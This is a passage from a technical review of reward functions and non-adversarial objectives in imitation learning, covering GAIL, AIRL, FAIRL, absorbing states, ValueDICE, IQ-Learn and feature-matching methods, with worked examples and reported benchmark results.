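In f-VIM with the forward KL, the reward is exp(V − 1), where V is the network's raw output. At V = 2 the reward is 2.7, at V = 10 it is about 8,100, and at V = 15 it is 1.2 million. A single pair with a large V can outweigh the rest of the batch. Training raises V on the expert's pairs and lowers it only on the learner's, so V keeps rising in places the learner has not yet reached. The same exponential appears in an image generator's gradient, but there it is multiplied by the slope of V and is not summed over the rest of an episode.

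For the reverse KL, the published activation makes the reward −1 − V, where a high V indicates that the pair came from the learner. This reward is only linear in V, but nothing keeps V from growing on pairs the expert never visits, so the reward can fall without limit. The discriminator's gradient also contains exp(V) on the expert's pairs.

Arumugam and colleagues tried both versions on simulated robots, and none of their initial runs finished, because the gradients exploded. They then capped the length of the gradient, a standard precaution, and tested a range of caps on two robots, Hopper and Ant. With the forward KL, training now finished, but the policies were worse than those from the bounded reward described below. With the reverse KL, some caps still led to crashes, and the others produced policies that had learned almost nothing. Ghasemipour and colleagues had avoided such crashes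 by limiting the discriminator's raw output to between −10 and 10, which also limits the reward.

### Four rewards compared

An ordinary classifier's raw output estimates the log density ratio ℓ = log(ρ_expert/ρ_learner) = log D − log(1 − D). At ℓ = 2, the expert visits a pair about 7.4 times as often as the learner, and at ℓ = −2 the reverse is true.

| Method | Reward | In terms of ℓ | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
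|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL, positive form | −log(1 − D) | log(1 + exp(ℓ)) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GAIL, negative form | log D | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ × D/(1 − D) | −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |

The two forms of GAIL have led to contradictory descriptions of it. Ghasemipour and colleagues use the negative form, which is nearly flat when ℓ is high, and conclude that GAIL only discourages the learner from doing something more often than the expert. Chirra and colleagues use the positive form, which is nearly flat when ℓ is low, and conclude that GAIL only encourages the learner to do more of what it does less often than the expert. AIRL's reward is the sum of the two forms and changes with ℓ at the same rate whether ℓ is high or low.

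Unlike the other rewards, FAIRL's peaks at 0.37 when ℓ = −1 and falls steeply as ℓ increases further. Even with raw outputs limited to 10, it can fall to about −220,000. Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced it because they believed that the forward KL's usual reward, the density ratio, gave the policy no signal in f-MAX, their general method. The ratio does give a signal during a policy step, which holds the reward fixed. Ho and Ermon derive the gradient of a closely related objective in the same way. In practice, f-MAX with the forward KL fails because its rewards can be very large. For example, a pair that takes up 10% of the expert's time and 0.01% of the learner's has a reward of 1,000.

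FAIRL's formula creates a different problem because it can move the learner away from the expert. In the van example, the expert is on each side of the lane half the time and the learner is on the right 80% of the time. FAIRL's reward is 0.29 on the right and −2.29 on the left, so the next policy step moves the van further right.

A reward that rises smoothly with the density ratio u always gives a descent direction for some f-divergence. With a perfect discriminator, f-VIM's reward is u f′(u) − f(u). Its slope is u f″(u), which is never negative when f is convex. Conversely, for any smoothly rising reward r(u), choosing f so that f″(u) = r′(u)/u makes r the f-VIM reward for that f, up to a constant. AIRL's reward and both forms of GAIL's rise with u everywhere, while FAIRL's rises only where ℓ is below −1.

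FAIRL nevertheless matched AIRL in the experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues. They suggest that the learner first spreads over rare behaviour and then moves inwards towards what the expert does most. A learner that is still far from the expert may also have most of its pairs below ℓ = −1, where the reward rises as pairs become more expert-like. But FAIRL was harder to tune. They searched reward scales from 64 to 256 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL, and AIRL worked over a wider range of settings on Ant. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL did poorly on both of their sets of tasks and blamed its steep, unlimited penalty. It may also have done poorly because it gives more reward to the less expert-like pair when ℓ is between −1 and 0, where they measured many of the learner's pairs in training runs with other rewards.

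### Ending or prolonging the episode

When the learner can affect how long an episode lasts, the constant which that calculation leaves undetermined can matter more than everything the discriminator has learned.

Suppose the expert drives into a parking space and the episode ends there. Most reinforcement learning code assigns zero reward after that. If the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, GAIL's positive form gives 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, driving around forever earns a total discounted reward of 69, and parking forfeits the rest of that sum. With the negative form, driving forever earns −69, so the learner does best by ending the episode as soon as it can, whether by parking or by crashing. Researchers call the tendency to prolong episodes *survival bias* and the tendency to end them early *termination bias*.

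Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrated the strength of this effect by training a policy with an untrained discriminator whose output was fixed at 0.5. The task was Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With the positive form of the reward and no demonstrations, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behaviour cloning did. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

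Even with a perfectly trained discriminator, a learner can earn more reward by repeating part of the route than by copying the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, which for the van could be the road, the entrance to the parking space and the space itself. The expert drives to the entrance and parks. The learner drives to the entrance, goes back to the road, returns to the entrance and then parks. The best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for driving to the entrance, 1.10 for parking and 0 for turning back. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's.

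Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, generalise the argument. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert action and nothing for any other. Instead of taking the final expert action, a learner can alternate between wrong and right actions forever. The final action is worth R, while the loop is worth R × γ/(1 − γ²). The loop is at least as good when γ is 0.618 or more, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50 times as much. If a wrong action earns −R instead of nothing, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is better. Jena and colleagues therefore recommend rewards that can have either sign, such as AIRL's.

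The experiments testing this used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end early only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the learner has not opened the red one first. DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The rates below are averages over three training runs.

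| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Always −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| AIRL's reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

A constant penalty solved Empty without any demonstrations, while GAIL's usual reward almost never finished any task.

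The ranking reverses when episodes end because the agent has failed. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, using five demonstrations each. Scores were scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's level. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends if the robot falls, −log(1 − D) and plain D scored between 1.01 and 1.11, while AIRL's reward and log D scored about zero. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, all eight formulas scored at least 0.88.

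AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but in practice it is still biased. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that an untrained learner is easy to recognise, so its early rewards are mostly negative and it learns to end episodes quickly. This leads it towards the goal in the grid worlds but makes it fall on Hopper. A positive reward can also be too high for poor imitation. Wang tested exp(D), which gives at least 1 per step even for behaviour nothing like the expert's, and it scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant.

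Choosing the sign by hand requires knowing whether ending the episode is good or bad, and imitation is supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. Kostrikov and colleagues instead use the discriminator to score the end of the episode too. When an episode finishes, their method adds an *absorbing state*, an artificial, specially marked state that leads only to itself. If the expert's recordings end with the car parked, the absorbing state counts as expert behaviour and continues to earn reward. At 0.69 per step, being parked earns the same 69 as driving in circles. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. GAIL's positive reward failed completely without absorbing states, even with 600 demonstrations, while the method with absorbing states learned quickly.

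The remedy also has a flaw, because the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. A learner that opens the wrong door reaches the same rewarded state as one that opens the right door, which probably explains the 0.26 on GoToDoor in the last row of the table. Jena and colleagues reimplemented the method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may also explain some of the weakness.

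### Choosing the reward first

Arumugam and colleagues solved the explosions by reversing the order of the design. Instead of choosing an activation g for the variational function and accepting whatever reward follows, they choose the reward r(V) first and set

T = g(V) = f*⁻¹(r(V)),

where f*⁻¹ is the inverse of the convex conjugate. The learner's reward f*(T) is then r(V), and the discriminator maximises

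(average of f*⁻¹(r(V)) over the expert's pairs) − (average of r(V) over the learner's pairs).

Any awkward scaling now appears in the expert's term, which affects only the discriminator. Arumugam and colleagues expected backpropagation, which trains the discriminator, to handle it. The reward has to stay in the range where f*⁻¹ exists, so they used the sigmoid r(V) = 1/(1 + exp(−V)), which lies between 0 and 1, and half of it for total variation.

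The paper focuses mainly on *imitation from observation*, where the recordings contain states but no actions, as a video of someone driving would. This rules out ordinary behaviour cloning, which needs the expert's action in each recorded state. The new method, f-VIMO, gives the discriminator two successive states instead of a state and an action. If the van is half a metre right of centre and then 40 centimetres right, the pair shows that it is steering back, but not how far the wheel turned. As before, the algorithm runs the policy, updates the discriminator, and takes a policy-gradient step on r(V). With the Jensen–Shannon divergence and GAIL's reward, f-VIMO becomes GAIFO, an observation-only version of GAIL from 2018.

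They also tested a discriminator penalty, (ψ/2) times the average squared gradient of T over the expert's data, with ψ = 10. It discourages the discriminator from changing further once the learner matches the expert. The paper's formula takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, but the image-generation penalty it builds on takes it with respect to the input. Anyone reproducing the results should therefore check the code.

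The experiments tested four divergences on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, using 20 demonstrations, 10 random seeds and 25 million steps of practice per run. Arumugam and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each method and reported the best, which makes all the methods look easier to use than they are.

When the demonstrations included actions, policies trained with each of the four divergences matched or nearly matched the expert on every task, and the discriminator penalty generally did not help. With only one demonstration, forward KL and total variation did slightly better than GAIL.

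Without actions, the choice of divergence mattered more. The forward KL and total variation stood out on Hopper, the reverse KL on HalfCheetah, and Jensen–Shannon and total variation on Walker. These gains depended on the discriminator penalty. The results give no general rule for choosing a divergence, since the ones that did well varied by robot.

On Ant, no method came close to the expert without access to the expert's actions. The reverse KL was only marginally better than GAIFO, and adding the penalty lowered performance. Ant's state has 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots, so a discriminator can use many more irrelevant details to tell the learner from the expert. Arumugam and colleagues leave open whether better techniques could close the gap or whether such large observations impose a real limit.

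They also tried swapping the expert and the learner in the variational bound, which is a simpler way to free the choice of reward. The reward can then be almost any function of V, without needing an inverse conjugate. With the forward KL, this did worse on Ant and Hopper, and on Ant it no longer reached the expert's level even with actions.

### What the sigmoid does to the divergence

The sigmoid limits the size of the reward and also changes the objective, according to a calculation from Arumugam and colleagues' formulas that assumes a perfect discriminator. They do not analyse the sigmoid's effect on the divergence themselves.

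For the forward KL, f*⁻¹(r) = 1 + log r. At a pair with density ratio u, the discriminator therefore maximises u(1 + log r) − r, per visit by the learner. The derivative is u/r − 1, which is positive until r reaches u. Since the sigmoid cannot exceed 1, the best reward is whichever is smaller, u or 1. Substituting it back gives a new f-divergence, with

f(u) = u log u for u up to 1, and f(u) = u − 1 above 1.

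The new divergence can never exceed 1, so the forward KL's infinite penalty for missed behaviour is gone. The divergence is only 0.0002 between the driver who stops on 2% of approaches to a blind junction and the learner that never stops. The method was chosen because it covers everything the expert does, but it now barely penalises the learner for missing the rare stop.

One advantage of this change is that the learner's average reward now measures progress. It was always 1 before, and is now 1 minus the total variation distance. For the van with occupancies of 0.8 and 0.2, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the average reward is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. Ghasemipour and colleagues objected to the forward KL, but Arumugam and colleagues suggest that it worked for them partly because their discriminator was not optimal. With the sigmoid reward, the objection would not apply even to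 an optimal discriminator.

The same method gives the best reward for the other divergences:

| Divergence | Best reward without a limit | Best reward with the sigmoid | Where the limited reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | The smaller of u and 1 | Ratios below 1 |
| Reverse KL | log u − 1 | The same, kept between 0 and 1 | Ratios from 2.7 to 7.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + u) | The smaller of log(1 + u) and 1 | Ratios below 1.7 |
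| Total variation | −½ or ½ | 0 or ½ | A jump at 1 |

Total variation is only halved, but the reverse KL is affected much more. Its reward is zero for every expert-to-learner ratio up to 2.7, so it is flat around a perfect match. Any learner that does everything at least 37% as often as the expert gets the best possible value. It could spend the other 63% of its time on the verge, where the expert never drives, even though the reverse KL is chosen mainly to discourage behaviour the expert didn't demonstrate.

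Yet this version reached near-expert scores with actions and was the best on HalfCheetah without them, probably because the discriminator never gets close to its optimum. Suppose it starts with r = 0.5 on both sides of the lane and takes one gradient step of size 1. For the van, the reward falls to 0.457 on the right and 0.494 on the left, which correctly favours moving left. With further training both rewards would fall towards zero, but in the experiments the discriminator had at most ten passes over the data per round. The reinforcement learning algorithm also rescaled the advantages in each batch, so a small difference in reward could affect the policy as much as a large one. These results therefore support the training procedure as a whole but provide little evidence about the reverse KL itself, and a better-trained discriminator could make the method worse.

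The sigmoid reward may also have helped because it is always positive. On Ant, Hopper and Walker, episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive reward at every step encourages it to stay upright. The original reverse-KL reward is −1 per step even at a perfect match, so it encourages falling early, and capping the gradient cannot correct that. This would explain why capping fixed the forward KL, whose reward is always positive, but not the reverse KL. Wang's results are consistent with this, since the bounded reward D and the unbounded −log(1 − D), both positive, did equally well on all three robots.

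Limiting a reward can also reduce performance. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a sigmoid to stabilise its own method and tests whether one also helps ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The sigmoid lowered the average score from 96 to 62, and the HalfCheetah score from 76 to 31. A sigmoid makes large rewards almost indistinguishable, so running fast is rewarded little more than running at a moderate speed.

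Bounded rewards remain common for legged robots, where training usually combines imitation with a task such as walking at a given speed. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the reward 1 − ¼(V − 1)², kept between 0 and 1, where V is the discriminator's raw score, near 1 for reference motion. A fixed range also makes it easier to weight imitation against the task, because a sudden jump in the discriminator's output can't overwhelm the task reward.

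### A reward found by search

Chirra and colleagues searched for a reward assignment function directly instead of deriving one from a divergence. They started with the four rewards in the first table. In each of ten generations, they gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, the code and scores of 20 pairs of existing functions, and it wrote one new function for each pair. They trained policies with each of the 200 candidates on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders and kept the ten functions whose policies behaved most like the expert, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. The search took three hours.

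The best function was

r(ℓ) = 0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

Since 0.5 × (tanh(ℓ) + 1) equals sigmoid(2ℓ), this reward is the product of two sigmoids, one twice as steep as the other. It is 0.002 at ℓ = −2, 0.25 at ℓ = 0 and 0.86 at ℓ = 2. Chirra and colleagues call the method DAIL, for discovered adversarial imitation learning. On the game used for the search, DAIL's Wasserstein distance to the expert was 20% lower than that of GAIL, the best of the four starting rewards, and its return was 12.5% higher.

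DAIL also did well on tasks outside the search. It beat the four older rewards on two other simplified games, Asterix and Breakout. On five simulated robots it had the highest mean score, although AIRL had a slightly higher median and did best on Reacher. DAIL still beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. On Hopper, DAIL scored 1.65 on a scale where the expert scores 1, so the learner must have behaved differently from the expert. A higher return therefore does not always mean better imitation.

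Episode length explains part of the difference in scores. The robot tasks had fixed-length episodes, but the games did not, because fixing their length made performance much worse. Chirra and colleagues attribute AIRL's poor results on the games to negative rewards that encourage ending early. A reward derived from another divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, fits this explanation. It is negative whenever the learner visits a pair more often than the expert, and it scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on the robots but about zero on both games. GAIL's and DAIL's rewards are both always positive, so the sign does not explain DAIL's lead over GAIL.

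Chirra and colleagues attribute that lead to DAIL's smaller reward for poor behaviour. During training, most log ratios lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random play. At ℓ = −1.8, GAIL gives a reward of 0.15, over a fifth of its reward at a perfect match, while DAIL gives 0.004, less than a fiftieth of its own. To test this explanation, they trained policies on Space Invaders with each of DAIL's two sigmoids alone as the reward. The product of the two did best, followed by the steeper sigmoid and then the ordinary one. All three rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound alone cannot explain the gain. A second search on the same game found functions of similar shape, and a search on Breakout ranked the same formula, apart from a factor of two, among its top five.

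The result depends on how the discriminator is regularised. These are average scores over the three games:

| Discriminator training | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GAIL did better than DAIL both without a regulariser and with the entropy bonus. The averages also include Space Invaders, the game used for the search. Without that game, DAIL's lead under weight decay shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.05, but its leads under spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty remain large. The experiments used a gradient penalty by default, so DAIL's reward function may suit discriminators trained that way.

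Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that DAIL has no theoretical guarantee, because its reward does not come from a valid f-divergence. By the earlier calculation, this is slightly too pessimistic. The reward always rises with the density ratio, so with a perfect discriminator and fixed-length episodes, a small gradient step on the reward reduces some f-divergence. But this result does not cover imperfect discriminators or large steps, and DAIL's advantage over GAIL comes from those conditions.

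A reward that stays near zero for very poor behaviour can also give the learner too little signal to improve. *PDM* (2026), a method for legged robots, reports that discriminators can still become overconfident early in training, leaving rewards too small to distinguish from noise. If a learner's pairs all have ℓ near −4, DAIL's reward is about 0.000006 and almost flat, while AIRL's still rises by 1 for each unit of ℓ. *PDM* changes the learner's target rather than the reward formula. The learner matches a second policy that is still learning to follow the reference motion. This probably keeps the two sets of data similar enough for the discriminator's score to remain informative.

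The opposite problem occurred in *KlaskTron-IL*, where the discriminator's raw outputs covered such a narrow range that the reward barely changed between situations. The one useful feature the discriminator had found was staying close to the ball, which matched a term in the hand-written reward used to train the expert, but the policy did not exploit even that. The researchers suggest looking for such features in a discriminator and adding them to a hand-written reward, even when the discriminator's own output is too weak to train a policy.

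## Objectives that remove the adversarial game

A discriminator gives the policy a reward that changes whenever the policy improves. Several methods are designed to match occupancy measures without this changing reward. They rewrite the objective in terms of one value function, replace the game with a series of ordinary minimisations, or compute the reward from a formula. Only some of these methods remove the game completely; the others make it easier to manage.

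### ValueDICE: a value function in place of the reward

An adversarial method needs fresh runs of the policy in every round because its objective contains an average over the learner's own pairs. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to remove that average. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the reverse KL, starting from a formula known as the Donsker–Varadhan representation:

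KL(ρ_learner, ρ_expert) = the largest value, over all functions x, of (average of x over the learner's pairs) − log(average of exp(x) over the expert's pairs).

The best x is log(ρ_learner/ρ_expert), plus any constant. In the van example, the expert's occupancies are 0.5 on the right and 0.5 on the left, and the learner's are 0.8 and 0.2. With the constant set to zero, x is 0.470 on the right and −0.916 on the left. The average of x over the learner's driving is 0.193 and the formula's logarithm term is zero, so the formula gives the correct reverse KL of 0.193.

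The learner's average disappears in three steps.

1. Write x as a difference between successive values: x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × (the average of ν(s′, a′)), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would take there.
2. Average this over the learner's occupancy measure. If ν_t is the average of ν at step t, the result is (1 − γ) × (ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ + …). Everything after ν₀ cancels.
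3. The objective is now (1 − γ) × ν₀ − log(average of exp(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) over the expert's transitions).

Training adjusts ν to raise this quantity and the policy to lower it. Computing it requires only starting states, recorded transitions and the policy's actions in those states, so training can run *offline*, meaning without running the learner. Since ν is the discounted sum of future values of x, a low ν means the learner's future looks like the expert's. The policy learns directly from ν and needs no separate reward or critic. But ValueDICE is still a saddle-point problem, because the two networks are trained in opposite directions on the same objective.

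The logarithm also biases the training. In the van example, exp(x) is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability over the expert's driving, so its true average is 1 and the logarithm of that average is 0. With batches of two samples, the logarithm of the batch average is −0.11 on average, which raises the estimated KL from 0.19 to 0.30. With batches of 256 the error here would be below 0.001, but it grows when the density ratios vary more. There is a second bias because the exponential should contain an average over all possible next states, but the recording contains only one. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the usual correction for small batches made a negligible difference, and they left both biases in place. The simulated robots in their benchmarks have deterministic dynamics, so the second bias doesn't arise there.

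With few demonstrations, ν has few states to learn from. ValueDICE therefore mixes 10% of the learner's stored experience into both the expert's and the learner's distributions, except when it runs offline. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that this changes the original problem. A perfect copy of the expert is still the best policy, but the ranking of imperfect copies does change. For example, if the stored experience includes the verge, a learner that drives there no longer has an infinite divergence.

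### Did ValueDICE beat behaviour cloning?

With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the method with absorbing states, on every simulated robot except Walker2d. With ten demonstrations, it learned faster on all of them, but behaviour cloning also reached the expert's level. More surprisingly, ValueDICE also beat behaviour cloning when trained offline on a single demonstration.

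Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, doubted that the objective explained ValueDICE's good results. Offline, ValueDICE has no data on what happens in states the expert never visited, so it can't gain the usual benefit of matching states. They proved that when γ = 0 and there are finitely many states and actions, behaviour cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDICE. For a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between occupancies, they proved that behaviour cloning's solution is the only optimum when there is only one demonstration. They could not prove the same for ValueDICE with γ above 0.

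Their experiments support the suspicion. With weight decay, behaviour cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. Their cloned policy was also deterministic, whereas the original comparison used one that learned its own randomness. They found that learning the randomness with shared hidden layers hurt performance. The benchmark also contributed, because its transitions are deterministic and its starting states vary little, so a cloned policy rarely reaches an unfamiliar state.

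When Li and colleagues thinned out the demonstration, ValueDICE lost this advantage and did worse than both GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic. In a complete recording, the expert's action in the next state s′ is also recorded. After thinning it usually isn't, so ν(s′, a′) is a guess, which probably explains the failure. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that ValueDICE also sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy on HalfCheetah, in experiments with demonstrations from four sources, including policies trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms.

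### IQ-Learn: when a single maximisation remains

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar change of variables but chooses the policy by a formula. The usual version minimises a χ² divergence, which is the average of (ρ_learner/ρ_expert − 1)² over the expert's pairs. For the van, this divergence is 0.36. Like the reverse KL, it is infinite if the learner does something the expert never does.

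1. Begin with a game over a reward r and a policy. The reward maximises, and the policy minimises, (average of r − r²/(4α) over the expert's pairs) − (average of r over the learner's pairs) − (the policy's entropy). With the best reward, this equals α times the χ² divergence, minus the entropy.
2. Define the *soft value* V(s) as the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a. Then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average of V(s′)), and for a given policy each reward corresponds to exactly one Q.
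3. By the same cancellation as in ValueDICE, the learner's average reward plus its entropy equals (1 − γ) × (the average of V over starting states).
4. For a given Q, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). With that policy, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions.
5. Substitute this into the objective. What remains is to choose Q to maximise (average of r − r²/(4α) over the expert's transitions) − (1 − γ) × (average of V over starting states), where r now stands for Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

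The policy no longer appears in the objective. With finitely many actions, the objective is concave in Q in the region that contains the solution, so it has a single maximum. This concavity does not carry over to the weights of a neural network, but training still only maximises the objective, with no opposing player minimising it.

IQ-Learn's policy is slightly more random than the expert's. Suppose the van makes one decision, and the expert turns left with probability 0.9. IQ-Learn turns left with probability 0.78 when α = 0.5 and 0.88 when α = 5. The entropy term causes the shift, as the entropy bonus did in GAIL. Without the penalty on r, this one-step version is exactly behaviour cloning.

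Steering angles are continuous, so IQ-Learn cannot sum over every possible action. It instead trains a policy network to approximate the formula in step 4, which means alternating between updates to two networks again. Each policy update moves the policy towards the formula's answer for the current Q. ValueDICE's policy instead follows the gradient of the shared objective, which can lead away from that answer. Garg and colleagues prove that IQ-Learn's updates reach the solution after enough exact steps.

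Garg and colleagues also propose dropping ValueDICE's logarithm. The reverse KL can be written as the largest value of (average of x over the learner's pairs) − (average of exp(x) over the expert's pairs) + 1, which contains no logarithm of a batch average. In early tests by Kostrikov and colleagues, an f-divergence form of the KL did poorly. In a lunar-landing simulation, Garg and colleagues found that their version did about as well as the one with the logarithm, while the standard f-divergence form did noticeably worse. Their version is still biased because it sees only one next state, and IQ-Learn's squared penalty has the same bias whenever the dynamics are random.

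### Keeping the values finite

The best reward for the χ² version is 2α × (1 − ρ_learner/ρ_expert). The learner in the earlier example visits the verge 1,000 times as often as the expert, so the reward there is −999 when α = 0.5. Each value estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so extreme values spread along the road.

For continuous actions, Garg and colleagues found it more stable to penalise large rewards on the learner's pairs as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this practical fix does. It replaces the divergence between expert and learner with a χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of the two, and that divergence is always finite. In their version the best reward is

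r = 2 × (ρ_expert − ρ_learner) / (ρ_expert + ρ_learner),

which is −1.996 on the verge and can never go below −2 or above 2. With γ = 0.99, no sum of discounted rewards can then exceed 200, so the method can clip its value targets.

The same analysis shows that the original recipe is wrong to use the policy formula in step 4. That formula is no longer the best response once the penalty is added, because the penalty depends on the learner's own distribution. LS-IQ trains an extra critic to account for the difference. It also gives absorbing states a proper value. IQ-Learn assumes that these states earn zero reward, which can again favour longer or shorter episodes.

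SQIL, a simpler related method, fixes the reward at 1 for the expert's state-action pairs and 0 for the learner's. LS-IQ is very similar, with fixed rewards of 2 and −2. Garg and colleagues warn that SQIL has no unique solution to converge to, because a pair that appears in both datasets gets a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which dataset it is sampled from.

### Minimising an upper bound

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, keep the discriminator but change what the policy does with it. A discriminator's reward is accurate only for the policy that produced its data, which is why adversarial methods must take small steps. For an old policy and a new one, the reverse KL splits into

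KL(ρ_new, ρ_expert) = KL(ρ_new, ρ_old) + (average of log(ρ_old/ρ_expert) over the new policy's pairs).

The discriminator estimates the ratio in the last term. The other term depends on states that the new policy has not yet visited, but it can't be larger than the divergence between whole trajectories, which is

(1 / (1 − γ)) × (average of KL(π_new, π_old) over the new policy's states).

This substitution gives an upper bound on the reverse KL that is exact when the new policy equals the old one. Any new policy that lowers the bound therefore also lowers the reverse KL, however far it is from the old policy. The algorithm lowers the bound, runs the new policy, trains a new discriminator and repeats. With a perfect discriminator, it approaches a stationary point of the reverse KL.

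The published objective leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ), and the guarantee fails without it. Suppose the van chooses one of two lanes at the start and stays there. The expert chooses each lane half the time, the old policy chooses the right-hand lane 60% of the time, and γ is 0.99. With the factor, the best new policy matches the expert in one round. Without the factor, it always takes the left-hand lane, and the reverse KL rises from 0.02 to 0.69.

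Arenz and Neumann also argue that AIRL is a non-adversarial method, because its policy step has the same form as theirs. But AIRL also lacks the factor, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Their comparison explains why AIRL's learned reward can be useful after training. A plain density-ratio reward becomes flat once the learner matches the expert. AIRL's full reward function instead approaches the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which could be used to train another policy from scratch.

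Their offline version, O-NAIL, takes its value function from ValueDICE. On HalfCheetah it worked best with 1,000 value updates and 10,000 policy updates per round, compared with 5 and 1 for ValueDICE. It appeared to outperform ValueDICE on four simulated robots, but Arenz and Neumann stress that they did not aim to show a practical advantage. Neither method used regularisation, and both started from a cloned policy. With a random start, ValueDICE did about as well as before, but O-NAIL learned nothing, because a thoroughly trained density ratio gives no useful direction when expert and learner data don't overlap.

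### Matching average features

Some methods go further and compute the reward directly. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, describe each state by a list of numbers, its *features*, and compare the discounted totals of these features along the expert's and the learner's trajectories. Among all rewards that are weighted sums of the features, with a limit on the size of the weights, the one that best separates expert from learner has weights proportional to

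w = (the expert's feature totals) − (the learner's feature totals).

The reward weight w is the expert's average feature value minus the learner's, so no network has to search for it. Suppose the only feature is the distance to the right of the lane's middle, and the averages are 0 for the expert and 0.5 metres for the learner. Then w is negative, and the policy gets more reward for being further left. The weight shrinks to zero as the learner's average approaches the expert's. With fixed features, following this reward amounts to gradient descent on the squared distance between the expert's and learner's averages, so the policy has no opponent.

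The choice of features determines what the learner copies. In the example with the tree, the expert passes 2 metres to the left or right equally often, so its average position is 0, the same as for a learner that drives into the trunk. Adding the squared position as a feature distinguishes them, because its average is 4.09 for the expert and 0.09 for the learner. In practice the method, SFM, learns its features during training, and features from a network that predicts the next state worked best. Random features did well on a four-legged robot but poorly on the other bodies.

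SFM needs the expert's states but not the expert's actions, and the learner has to practise in the environment. One network both estimates the policy's future feature totals and serves as the policy's critic. Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration, a million steps of practice and ten random seeds. Its average score was 16% above its competitors'. The adversarial baselines used a gradient penalty, a decaying learning rate and a special optimiser, none of which SFM needed. Their performance also fell more than SFM's when a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policies. But the adversarial baselines all learned from states alone, so the result does not show that SFM beats a well-tuned method that also learns from actions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that SFM does not solve the problem of exploration.

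### Rewards from transport and from fitted densities

*Optimal transport* methods try to reduce the Wasserstein distance. PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning, 2021) pairs each of the learner's steps with the nearest unused part of the demonstrations and gives more reward for shorter distances. It needs no discriminator. The pairing is greedy, so it gives only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the expert was at 0 and 1 metres, and the learner visits 0.6 and then 1.5. Greedy pairing matches 0.6 with 1 and then has to match 1.5 with 0, for an average distance of 0.95, while the best pairing averages 0.55. IQ-Learn can also minimise a Wasserstein distance, but Garg and colleagues found that version harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

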